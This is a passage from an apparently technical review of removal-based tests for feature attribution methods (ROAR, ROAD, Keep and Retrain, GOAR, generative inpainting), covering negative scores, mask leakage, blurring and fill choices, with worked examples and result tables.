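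When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They infer that gradients for one image also highlight places where the useful evidence lies in *other* images, and they prove this for a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task. So at least some of the bad results for gradients come from the gradients and not from retraining. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, and the model may well be sensitive to a digit-like mark appearing in the empty block, but they will still mislead someone who wants to know what produced this prediction.

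### How negative scores distort the test

Cai and colleagues suspect that many attributions fail ROAR because of the test itself. ROAR removes pixels with negative scores last. Cai and colleagues argue that these pixels are often informative, and that removing the other pixels makes them more informative.

Their images of handwritten digits show how this happens. In one picture of a 7, the pixels with negative scores form a stroke shaped like a 1. ROAR erases the rest of the 7 and leaves that stroke. In a picture of a real 1, the same stroke is the main evidence for the label and has a positive score, so ROAR erases it. A new model can then learn that the stroke means 7.

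Suppose there are ten digits with 100 images each, and the stroke appears in every 1 and in half of the 7s. Of the 150 images with the stroke, 50 are 7s. Removing the stroke from the 1s leaves it only in 7s, so any image that still has it must be a 7. The mutual information between the stroke and the label "7", which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, rises from 0.06 to 0.19 bits.

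Cai and colleagues call the stroke secondary evidence for 7, meaning evidence that two classes share but that is more useful for the other one. If $S_2$ is the secondary evidence for class $y$, $I$ is mutual information in the original data and $\tilde{I}$ is mutual information after removal, their first theorem is that

$$\tilde{I}(S_2; y) > I(S_2; y)$$

The proof uses an approximation that can fail when there are few classes. Suppose there are three classes of 100 images, and a feature appears in every image of the first class, ten of the second and none of the third. The feature is then strong evidence against the second class. Removing it from the first class leaves it in only ten images, all from the second class. Its presence now identifies the second class with certainty, but the mutual information between the feature and membership in that class falls from 0.13 to 0.05 bits because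 so few images contain it. The mechanism is real, but its strength depends on the number of classes and on how they share features.

Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose as they masked more words. They computed each attribution for the correct label, so a word such as "bad" could be masked in negative reviews but left in positive ones, where its presence revealed the correct label. This might also explain some of the poor results for Integrated Gradients in their experiments, since its scores can be negative while their plain gradient scores can't.

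Cai and colleagues trace their theorem to an effect in two-class problems that Lundberg and colleagues had called information swapping. An early version of the Lundberg work, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), compares attribution methods on 21 measures but leaves out retraining because it "can produce misleading results in certain situations".

A second theorem shows why a good attribution can give negative scores to parts of the object itself. Classifiers usually turn raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others. Suppose that the only two classes, "horse" and "pony", each have a raw score of 1 and therefore a probability of 50%. A mane adds 1 to the raw score for "horse" and 2 to the raw score for "pony". The probability of "horse" falls to 27%, so the mane correctly gets a negative score for that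 probability, although it is part of the horse and raised the raw score for "horse".

### Keeping features and fine-tuning the model

The simplest remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, so that features with strong evidence are removed first, whichever class they support. This explains why squaring the scores helped in the ROAR experiments. The sign is unlikely to explain every poor result, because Shah and colleagues also ignored it and still got negative results for ResNets.

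Ranking features by the size of their scores doesn't address redundancy, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored features and remove the rest. An attribution then does well if its top features are sufficient for the task, even if they don't include every copy of the same information. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this approach, called Keep and Retrain, because it separated attributions less than ROAR did. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison exaggerated the differences under ROAR because it mixed signed scores, which ROAR distorts, with squared scores, which it doesn't.

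Keeping features instead of removing them still doesn't test the original model. In the two-column table, a new model is always right whether the tester keeps A or B. Cai and colleagues come closer by also adjusting the explained model instead of training a new one. In the version they favour, they freeze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and fine-tune that layer on the altered images.

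If the frozen layers of the model in the example read only column A, keeping A gives 100% accuracy and keeping B gives 50%, so the test identifies the correct attribution. But if the frozen layers pass on both columns and only the last layer ignores B, fine-tuning can teach the last layer to use B, and the original problem returns.

Fine-tuning also takes much less computation. Cai and colleagues say it takes a hundredth as much when the tester uses 10% of the training images for 10% of the usual number of passes. In their own small experiments, the number of images and passes implies a reduction of 30 to 300 times, depending on the dataset. The tester also needs attributions for only a tenth of the training images.

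They compared the tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs), removing 90% of the pixels each time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Lower is better for "remove" and higher is better for "keep".

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, remove and retrain | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, keep and retrain | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
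| MNIST, keep and tune last layer | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, remove and retrain | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and tune last layer | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL-10, remove and retrain | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, keep and retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10, keep and tune last layer | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

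Under ROAR, all three attribution methods did worse than random, and Integrated Gradients was the worst of them on MNIST but the best on STL-10. When Cai and colleagues kept the top pixels instead of removing them, the methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets, with Integrated Gradients first. However, its lead on CIFAR-10 after full retraining was well within the variation between runs.

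The table also shows that, given a random tenth of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, a fully retrained network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 19.1% for one with only its last layer fine-tuned. The pixels were equally informative in both cases, so most of the lost accuracy must come from frozen layers that can't extract useful features from such unusual images. Retraining was supposed to remove this distribution shift, but tuning only the last layer leaves much of it in place. Testers seem to have to choose between staying close to the original model and letting it adapt to the altered images.

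### Integrated Gradients on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used two existing networks, ResNet50 and the vision transformer Swin, and tuned only the last layer of each. They added several attribution methods, including gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by its pixel value, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise along the path from the reference input. In the "keep" columns below, they removed the 40% of pixels with the lowest scores, and in the "remove" columns, the 40% with the largest scores of either sign.

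| Attribution | ResNet50, keep | ResNet50, remove | Swin, keep | Swin, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Gradient times input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50 but poorly on Swin. On Swin, keeping its top pixels was only a little better than keeping random ones, and removing the pixels it scored most strongly hurt performance less than removing random ones.

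Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The network's output may level off along most of the path, making nearly all the gradients in the average uninformative. Features can also cancel each other out. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two features equal, so both gradients are zero. Neither feature gets any credit, although changing either alone would change the output. Adding noise takes the path off this line, which would explain why the smoothed version did so much better.

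### Judging a test by the winner it picks

Before giving their results, Cai and colleagues argue from theory that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad, and that SmoothGrad should beat the plain gradient. They then count their tests' agreement with this order as support for the tests, and ROAR's disagreement as a sign of distortion. But removal tests exist because a method with good theory behind it can still give unfaithful attributions. If a test counts as valid only when it ranks Integrated Gradients first, its results can't be evidence for Integrated Gradients.

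The collapse on Swin shows that the new tests can produce an unwelcome result. Cai and colleagues attributed the collapse to Integrated Gradients, although they had attributed the method's poor ROAR score on MNIST to the test. Both explanations may be correct, but the scores alone don't justify treating the two failures differently.

The tests also replace removed pixels with the same reference input that the winning method, Integrated Gradients, uses. Cai and colleagues argue that a different replacement would bias the test by changing what "absent" means. On MNIST this match may determine the result. When they removed the 90% of pixels with the largest Integrated Gradients scores and tuned the last layer, accuracy was 11.35% in every run, which is the share of 1s among the MNIST test images. A network would get this accuracy if it answered "1" to a set of blank images. The removal probably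 left the images blank because the reference was black, like the background, so only the digit's pixels could have nonzero scores. Ranking pixels by brightness, without looking at the model, would erase the digit just as completely and would probably do well in the "keep" test too, so it would be a useful control alongside the random ranking.

The argument about negative scores doesn't depend on which method performs best. If it is right, pixels with large negative scores should help a retrained model. The MNIST results fit this: with only the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels left, a new network was right 97.0% of the time, against 78.6% for a random tenth. This is a good reason to distrust ROAR for signed attributions. Showing that the fine-tuning tests are more accurate would take a task like BlockMNIST, where the tester already knows which part of the image the model uses.

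## How the shape of the removed region distorts the score

Hooker and colleagues' case for retraining depends on the grey area in an altered image revealing nothing about the class. This holds when the tester removes pixels at random, but an attribution puts the grey area in a different place in each image, and that place can depend on what the image shows. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, pointed out that a retrained network gains cues the original never had, such as the positions of the missing pixels.

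Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester greys out the side containing it. A new network trained on these pictures can still classify every one correctly from the position of the grey area. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the tester wrongly concludes that the attribution missed the evidence. This problem is called mask leakage, because the new network gets the class from the mask, which records the pixels the tester removed.

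### Splitting the outcome into three terms

Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image. Rong and colleagues use the mutual information $I(x';C)$ as a stand-in for retrained accuracy. It sets limits on accuracy without fixing it exactly, but more information nearly always allows higher accuracy. They split it as follows:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

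The first term, the feature information, is what the altered image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. The tester wants to measure this term. The mask information, $I(C;M)$, is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask still adds for someone who has already seen the altered image. It offsets the mask information when the hole is hard to find.

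A fixed fill such as grey makes the removed region easy to find, so the altered image reveals the whole mask. The mask therefore adds no information beyond what is in the image, which means the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the outcome.

In the left-or-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally common. With a grey fill, the three terms give 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a new network can classify every image correctly. If the tester could fill the hole undetectably, the terms would give 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, which is the right result for a good attribution. For this reason, ROAD fills removed pixels using their neighbours.

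The name "feature information" is slightly misleading because the mask term includes any information that is in both the mask and the remaining pixels. Suppose an attribution removes only one corner pixel, on the left if the object is on the left and on the right otherwise. The object remains in full view, yet the first term is zero because the mask already determines the class. A large mask term therefore means that a new network could infer the class from the mask, but it might be using the pixels instead.

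### A network trained on masks alone

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on real photographs by training a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10, without pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged by ordinary SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to tell replaced pixels from original ones. The small network made almost no errors when every removed pixel had the same value, so the mitigator was close to zero.

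This experiment does not fully support Rong and colleagues' conclusion that the pixel values play little part in the evaluation. If a mask traces the outline of a horse and the remaining pixels show the same outline, a retrained network could use either.

Changing the fill gives better evidence. With a fixed fill and retraining, ordinary SmoothGrad ranked worst of four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best when the least relevant were removed first. Leakage would produce this pattern because it keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against an attribution in the first order and in its favour in the second. With ROAD's fill, the same method ranked best in both orders.

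Leakage may also have contributed to a surprising result from Keep and Retrain. On Birdsnap, Hooker and colleagues kept only the tenth of pixels that this method ranked highest, and accuracy was within 1.3 points of that on intact photographs. So few pixels seem unlikely to contain nearly everything a network can use to tell bird species apart.

Leakage is mainly a problem for tests that retrain. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, note that the shape and position of a filled patch can also influence a network that has not been retrained. But that network was never trained on images where particular holes went with particular classes.

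### Why a mask carries the class

Most attribution methods explain the score for one chosen class, so their masks depend on that choice. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that if the tester chooses the true label, the top-ranked features can predict the label better than the complete input does. In their example, a patient whose notes say "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The word "denies" counts against a return, so an attribution for "will return" ranks it low. Removing that word raises the apparent chance to 80%.

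This leak comes from leaving out contrary evidence, so better replacement values would not stop it. Madsen and colleagues had a similar problem when they computed attributions for the correct label of each review. Jethani and colleagues say that using the model's predicted class instead prevents the leak on average. For a particular input, though, an explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely.

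Explainers that learn which features to select can leak much more. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together, one to select a few features of each input and the other to predict the label from that selection. Training rewards accurate predictions however the networks achieve them, so the first network can classify the input and encode the predicted label in its choice of features.

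On handwritten digits, a method of this kind called L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its second network identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A pixel's brightness isn't enough to identify a digit, but the choice of pixel can encode the answer, since there are 784 positions and only ten digits. A separate network, trained on images with randomly hidden pixels, had never learned this code and was right 11.4% of the time on the same selections. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, accuracy on L2X's selections was 75.0% with its own second network and 54.0% with a separate network trained on randomly hidden pixels.

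ROAR would not expose such a code, because it trains its new network on the explainer's own masks. A network trained on random masks is not a complete safeguard either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports text explanations that such a network failed to flag, even though the researchers had built them from words statistically associated with the predicted label.

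Gradient-based attributions are not trained to encode the class in their masks. The 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 masks is a by-product of explaining one class at a time, which makes it harder for a tester to anticipate.

### Solid patches remove more than scattered pixels

Mask leakage keeps retrained accuracy too high, but a second distortion lowers it, even when the mask reveals nothing about the class. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels, neither of which depends on the model or the image. One removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single randomly placed rectangle. The table gives retrained accuracy in per cent on CUB-200, the dataset of bird photographs they used.

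| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

With half of the pixels gone, the difference is 43 points, although neither mask has anything to do with what the classifier relies on.

The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side. If a tester removes half of the pixels at random, a given pixel has only a 1 in 256 chance of losing all eight neighbours, so a retrained network can nearly always estimate a missing pixel from one beside it. In the middle of a large removed rectangle, there are no nearby pixels left to estimate from.

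Without retraining, the score favors methods that highlight scattered pixels, because scattered holes disturb the network most. This helps explain why plain gradients beat Grad-CAM when Wang and Wang flipped pixels. Retraining removes that advantage and favors methods that highlight solid patches.

### Blurring an attribution

Blurring a map of scores makes its mask less scattered. For example, in a strip of eight pixels with scores 0, 9, 0, 0, 5, 6, 4, 0, the second, fifth and sixth pixels have the three highest scores. Averaging each score with its two neighbours moves the three highest scores to the fifth, sixth and seventh pixels, so the tester removes one continuous stretch and keeps the isolated pixel that originally scored 9.

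A blur filter has access to the map but not to the model. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing a signal without consulting its source can't add information about the source. Song and colleagues write this as

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where $X$ is the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, and $Z$ stands for the model together with the attribution method. If ROAR measured how much a map reveals about the model, blurring should not systematically improve its results.

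Song and colleagues applied a slight Gaussian blur to nine kinds of map on three image datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Blurring lowered retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of the 81 comparisons. It improved the ROAD result in 78. Replacing each score with the highest one nearby improved 74 of the ROAR results and 76 of the ROAD results. These counts show only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a slight blur hardly alters them.

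ROAD's failure to correct this makes sense, because its fill can restore a scattered pixel quite accurately from the pixels around it but can't restore the inside of a large patch. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD to guard against leakage through the shape of the removed pixels, and its method gets the best gap between the two removal orders on three ImageNet classifiers. Using ROAD deals with leakage, but the shape of the masks may still have helped in some other way.

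Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each mask, which is low when the removed pixels are clustered and high when they are scattered. Among the unblurred maps, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. However, each fit uses only a few methods, and good attributions might also tend to be smooth. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence because it changes a map's smoothness while keeping the model and images the same.

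### The two-coin example in numbers

Song and colleagues' coin-flip example shows how a map can lose information and still get a better ROAR result. Two fair coins are each recorded as 0 or 1, and the label is the first coin. The attribution is (2, 1) for models that rely on the first coin and (1, 2) for models that rely on the second. If both kinds of model are equally common, the attribution carries 1 bit of information about the model.

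The tester removes the higher-scored coin by setting it to 0, then trains a new model on the mixture of altered inputs.

| Altered input | How often | Best guess for the label | How often the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 1 | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 25% | either | 50% |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 0 | 75% |

Overall accuracy is 75%. Suppose a processing rule replaces the two scores with their sum and a slightly smaller number. The scores in both attributions add up to 3, so every model gets the same map, for example (3, 2.9), which doesn't show which coin the model uses. The tester now always removes the first coin, and accuracy falls to 50%.

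Song and colleagues chose a rule that happens to put the informative coin first. A rule that put the second coin first would have raised accuracy to 100%, so the example proves only that useless processing *can* improve the result. Only the experiments on photographs suggest that blurring gives a systematic advantage.

### Blurring can also remove noise

Some gains from blurring may be real. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it may still improve a noisy ranking of pixels, just as the average of several readings from a faulty thermometer may be closer to the true temperature than any single reading.

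Rao and colleagues found support for this in a different kind of test. They placed four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, computed an attribution for one class, and measured the share of the positive scores that fell on the matching photograph. Blurring the attributions greatly improved the results for Integrated Gradients. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients with the widest filter beat Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM was explaining only the last part of the network. The test removes nothing from the image, so a preference for solid holes can't explain the gain. However, the widest filter spanned 257 pixels, far wider than the blur in the ROAR experiments, and blurring gradient times input did not help on every network.

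Srinivas and Fleuret give another reason to care about whole regions. A bicycle is still recognisable after any single pixel is removed, but much harder to recognise without a wheel. The wheel's importance can't be worked out from the importance of its separate pixels, so a map that marks the whole wheel may describe the classifier better than one that marks a few points on the spokes.

Noise reduction can't be the whole explanation, though. At least one map in the blurring experiment was a control, either an edge filter or a random ranking, that doesn't use the model and so contains no noisy information about it for blurring to clean up. Yet blurring must have improved the control in at least four of its nine ROAR comparisons, because only five of the 81 comparisons across all maps went against blurring. The random rectangle is even clearer evidence, since it beats scattered removal without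 any attribution.

The preference can also affect how researchers process their maps. Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, ignores the signs of the scores and enlarges coarse maps smoothly. They note that this processing suits pixel removal and ROAR, and advise practitioners to choose the processing based on the evaluation metrics most relevant to their application. A version that kept the signs did worse on the removal tests but better on a different task, turning a handwritten 8 into a 3.

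### What remains of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead

SmoothGrad-Squared owes much of its reputation to ROAR, where it far outperformed the random ranking. But it tends to remove whole objects, so a random ranking that removes scattered pixels is too weak a control. Removing 90% of the pixels by SmoothGrad-Squared's ranking reduced accuracy on Birdsnap to 12.40%, while removing a random rectangle of the same size reduced accuracy on CUB-200 to 5.33%. The datasets and training differed, so these figures don't show which mask is better, but a mask can evidently reduce accuracy to near 10% without using any information about the model.

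A preference for solid patches would also explain some of the Keep and Retrain results. A solid patch contains less information than the same number of pixels spread across the image, so a method that marks whole objects should do badly when the tester keeps only its top pixels. VarGrad, which behaves much like SmoothGrad-Squared, scored ten points below the random ranking in that test on ImageNet.

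SmoothGrad-Squared did not keep its lead in Rong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 either. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, it ranked third among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, behind the unaveraged method, with both the fixed fill and ROAD's fill. But when they applied it to Guided Backpropagation and ran ROAD without retraining, the combination was among the best of eight methods.

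Part of the original finding probably still holds. Cai and colleagues' argument about negative scores doesn't depend on shape, and it explains the modest gain from squaring alone. But solid masks could account for the much larger gain, which appeared only with averaging over noisy copies.

A fairer control would match the shape of the masks, for example by removing from each photograph the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared selected for a different one. The masks would be just as solid but would not be based on the picture they were applied to. This control would be hard to beat, because photographers usually put their subject near the centre, so a mask made for one photograph would often cover the subject of another. Song and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution, reporting total variation alongside the ROAR results.

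### Shifting the image instead of cutting a hole

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) propose a test that removes no pixels. Their main objection to pixel removal is that each pixel is either removed completely or left untouched, so a few untouched pixels can keep accuracy high. They demonstrate this with an artificial dataset of 64 features, all of which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with some noise. Any single feature is enough to identify the class about 97% of the time, so the order of removal hardly matters. They tried attributions ranging from almost pure noise to the correct direction, and neither ROAR nor retraining with ROAD's fill could distinguish them.

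GOAR changes all the pixels gradually, in four steps.

1. Compute an attribution for each image.
2. Subtract it from the image at a chosen strength, so that high-scored pixels change most.
3. Add a little noise and use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to turn the result back into a realistic image.
4. Train a new network on these images, and count every image that the network has misclassified at this strength or a weaker one.

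The count is cumulative because images can become recognisable again. For example, if two classes lie at +1 and −1, shifting each towards the other by 1 puts both at 0, where no network can separate them. A shift of 2 swaps their positions, and a new network can learn the swapped positions.

The diffusion step deals with another form of leakage. Subtracting an attribution leaves a faint imprint of it in the image, and a new network can learn to predict the class from that imprint, much as it would from a hole. When Park and colleagues left this step out, every attribution scored worse than a random direction. With it, GOAR distinguished between methods on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored best.

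Park and colleagues also checked GOAR on logistic regression models, whose weights give a known correct answer. On a dataset of people's incomes, the GOAR results had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each attribution's top features matched the correct ones, compared with −0.75 for ROAR. Some of this agreement is built in, because the quickest way to lower a linear model's output by moving a fixed distance is to move along the weights. GOAR therefore gives better scores to attributions that resemble the weights, as gradients do and as methods that divide the output among the features may not.

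GOAR still requires retraining, so its results, like ROAR's, don't easily show what the original model used. It also needs a diffusion model for each kind of data. Processing CIFAR-10 takes three to four minutes on one graphics card, and Park and colleagues list the computation required as one of the method's main limitations. They accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the aim is only to rank them.

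They did not test whether blurring an attribution changes its GOAR result, but there is reason to suspect it would. The diffusion model can have difficulty removing an imprint that varies slowly across the image, and a blurred attribution consists mostly of slow variation. If the imprint survives, the new network can use it to predict the class and make fewer errors, so GOAR might penalise the smooth maps that ROAR favours.

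## The case for realistic replacements without retraining

If the tester fills the removed region well enough for the altered picture to look ordinary, the main reason for retraining disappears. The tester can then run the same network that the attribution explained, but the test's reliability depends on the filling method.

### Filling a pixel from its neighbours

ROAD, the test that Rong and colleagues propose, sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of the eight pixels around it:

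$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The direct neighbours are closer, so they get twice the weight, and the eight weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

When two missing pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are side by side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.40 to $p$ and 0.30 to $q$. Then $p = 0.40 + q/6$ and $q = 0.30 + p/6$, which gives about 0.46 for $p$ and 0.38 for $q$. A large hole produces thousands of linked equations, but each contains at most nine pixels. This makes the system sparse, so a computer can solve it quickly. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise to the filled pixels, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise them as exact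 averages of their neighbours.

They tried this on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each alone or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. Each version of the test ranks the methods from best to worst. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed value | ROAD's fill |
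|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed features were replaced with a fixed value, retraining changed the ranking of attribution methods almost completely. Retraining changed the ranking little when ROAD supplied the replacement values, so Rong and colleagues conclude that testers can skip retraining. Evaluating one attribution method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which retrains the model, and 33 seconds with ROAD.

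The conclusion applies more to the order of the methods than to the size of the effects. Rong and colleagues removed the half of the pixels that Integrated Gradients with ordinary SmoothGrad ranked as most relevant. With ROAD's fill, a retrained network classified 67.5% of the images correctly and the original network 45.6%. With a fixed value, the figures were 75.0% and 14.7%. ROAD's fill therefore reduced the gap between the two networks from 60 percentage points to 22, which is still large.

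The results also differed on Food-101, which has larger photographs. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was still 0.81 in both removal orders. But without retraining, as ROAD is meant to be used, the correlation between the two removal orders fell from 0.32 with a fixed value to −0.03 with ROAD's fill. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves often lay very close together here, so small differences could change the ranking.

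### What agreement between two tests establishes

ROAD ranks attribution methods similarly with and without retraining, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. A tester can therefore use the version without retraining, which takes less compute, to predict the ranking from the other. The correlations don't establish that either version measures faithfulness. Both use the same masks and the same fill, so they can share any error that comes from those, such as the preference for blurred attributions.

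Agreement between the removal orders is slightly stronger evidence, because the two orders alter different parts of each picture. But Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since an attribution can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but worse at finding relevant ones.

The appendix to Rong and colleagues' paper gives another reason for caution about judging a fill by the agreement between removal orders. They also filled the images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to detect its output. The GAN's fill was the hardest of the three to tell from original pixels, so it should have done best if agreement were a good measure of a fill's quality. Its correlations on CIFAR-10 were 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without, both well below those for ROAD's simple averages. Rong and colleagues also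 prefer the averages because the GAN needed training and tuning, added new patterns to a dog's coat, and produced visible faults when 90% of the pixels were missing.

### Letting a generator complete the picture

Averaging neighbours leaves a smooth smear in the middle of a large hole, where a generator can paint grass or sky. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, justify this by treating the removed region as something the classifier has not seen. They ask what the classifier would answer on average over all the ways the region could plausibly have looked:

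$$p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{new}} \sim p(x_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{kept}})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}, x_{\text{new}})\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the class, $x_{\text{kept}}$ is the visible part of the image, and $x_{\text{new}}$ is one possible filling of the hole. If three of four plausible fillings give "horse" a probability of 0.8 and the fourth gives it 0.4, the result is 0.7. Nobody knows the true distribution of fillings, so Chang and colleagues sample from a GAN that completes photographs.

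Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show that filling removed regions with grey can mislead a tester. A ResNet-50 gave one photograph a probability of 0.83 for "freight car". Greying out part of the car lowered this to 0.39, while greying out background regions but not the car lowered it to 0.003. A tester would conclude that the background mattered far more than the car. When an inpainter (a generator that fills holes in photographs) filled the same regions, the probability fell less, and it fell substantially only when the inpainter removed the whole car.

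They also measured how well each fill removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and used another classifier to identify the species. It was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, and for 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with noise. The grey and blurred versions still show the bird's outline, which probably explains part of their higher scores. But noise also leaves an outline and had the lowest score, so low accuracy doesn't establish that a fill removed the evidence cleanly, since the fill itself may have disrupted the classifier's predictions.

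Chang and colleagues judged fills by the opposite standard. They hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and preferred the fills that kept the classifier most confident of the original class. Each standard makes sense in its own experiment, because the bird is still in the picture when scattered pixels are hidden, but not when it is cut out. A removal test, however, starts with a few missing pixels and ends with the whole object gone. At some point in between, a fill that restores the original class becomes a bad fill, and neither experiment gives a way to find that point.

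### When the generator restores the evidence

An inpainter fills in a removed region based on the pixels that remain. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter worked well when the bird was removed from a photograph, because the surroundings were mostly leaves and sky. When they kept the birds in 50 photographs and had it fill in the background instead, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery.

This affects both removal orders. If the tester removes the least relevant pixels first, the remaining pixels are mostly horse, and the generator may fill in the field with more horse. If the tester removes the most relevant pixels first and the first step takes out only the head, a good generator uses the remaining neck to fill in a new head. The classifier's confidence then stays high, so an attribution that correctly ranked the head first gets a poor score.

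A generator is also a second opaque model. If the score falls, the classifier may have relied on the missing region, or the generator may have filled it with something odd. *GANMEX* argues that when a pre-trained GAN does the filling, the resulting heatmap reflects the GAN more than the classifier. Its own generator is trained partly on feedback from the classifier. When the researchers left the classifier out of that training, the attributions failed a check in which they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Chang and colleagues concede that their results can be no better than the generator, but expect the problem to shrink as generators improve. Better generators do produce fewer odd images, but they are also better at restoring the feature that was removed, such as the missing head.

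Using the same generator in an attribution method and in its test gives that method an advantage. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high when a fill replaces everything else. They tested it on 1,533 photographs by replacing pixels with a GAN's output, in order of their attribution scores, and counting how many replacements it took to lower the class score by a given amount. The version of FIDO that used the same GAN needed the fewest. They accept that this version may be better adapted to the test, but two versions with other fills that draw on the surroundings also beat those that used blur, noise or the mean colour. So the result doesn't depend on that particular GAN, but it could still depend on the attribution method and the test both filling from the surroundings.

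The mismatch can also go the other way, because an attribution may measure contributions against a reference input that the generator would never produce. Suppose a network relies on the white wall behind a horse, and Integrated Gradients uses a black reference input. The wall gets a high score for being white instead of black. A generator fills the hole with more white wall, so the output doesn't change and the attribution appears wrong, even though the test never measured the effect of changing the wall from black to white. *GANMEX* avoids part of this difficulty by using a generator to produce the reference input. To explain why a picture is classified as an apple and not an orange, it generates a realistic orange close to the original picture, so the attribution highlights colour rather than the roundness that both fruits share.

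### A fill that avoids adding evidence

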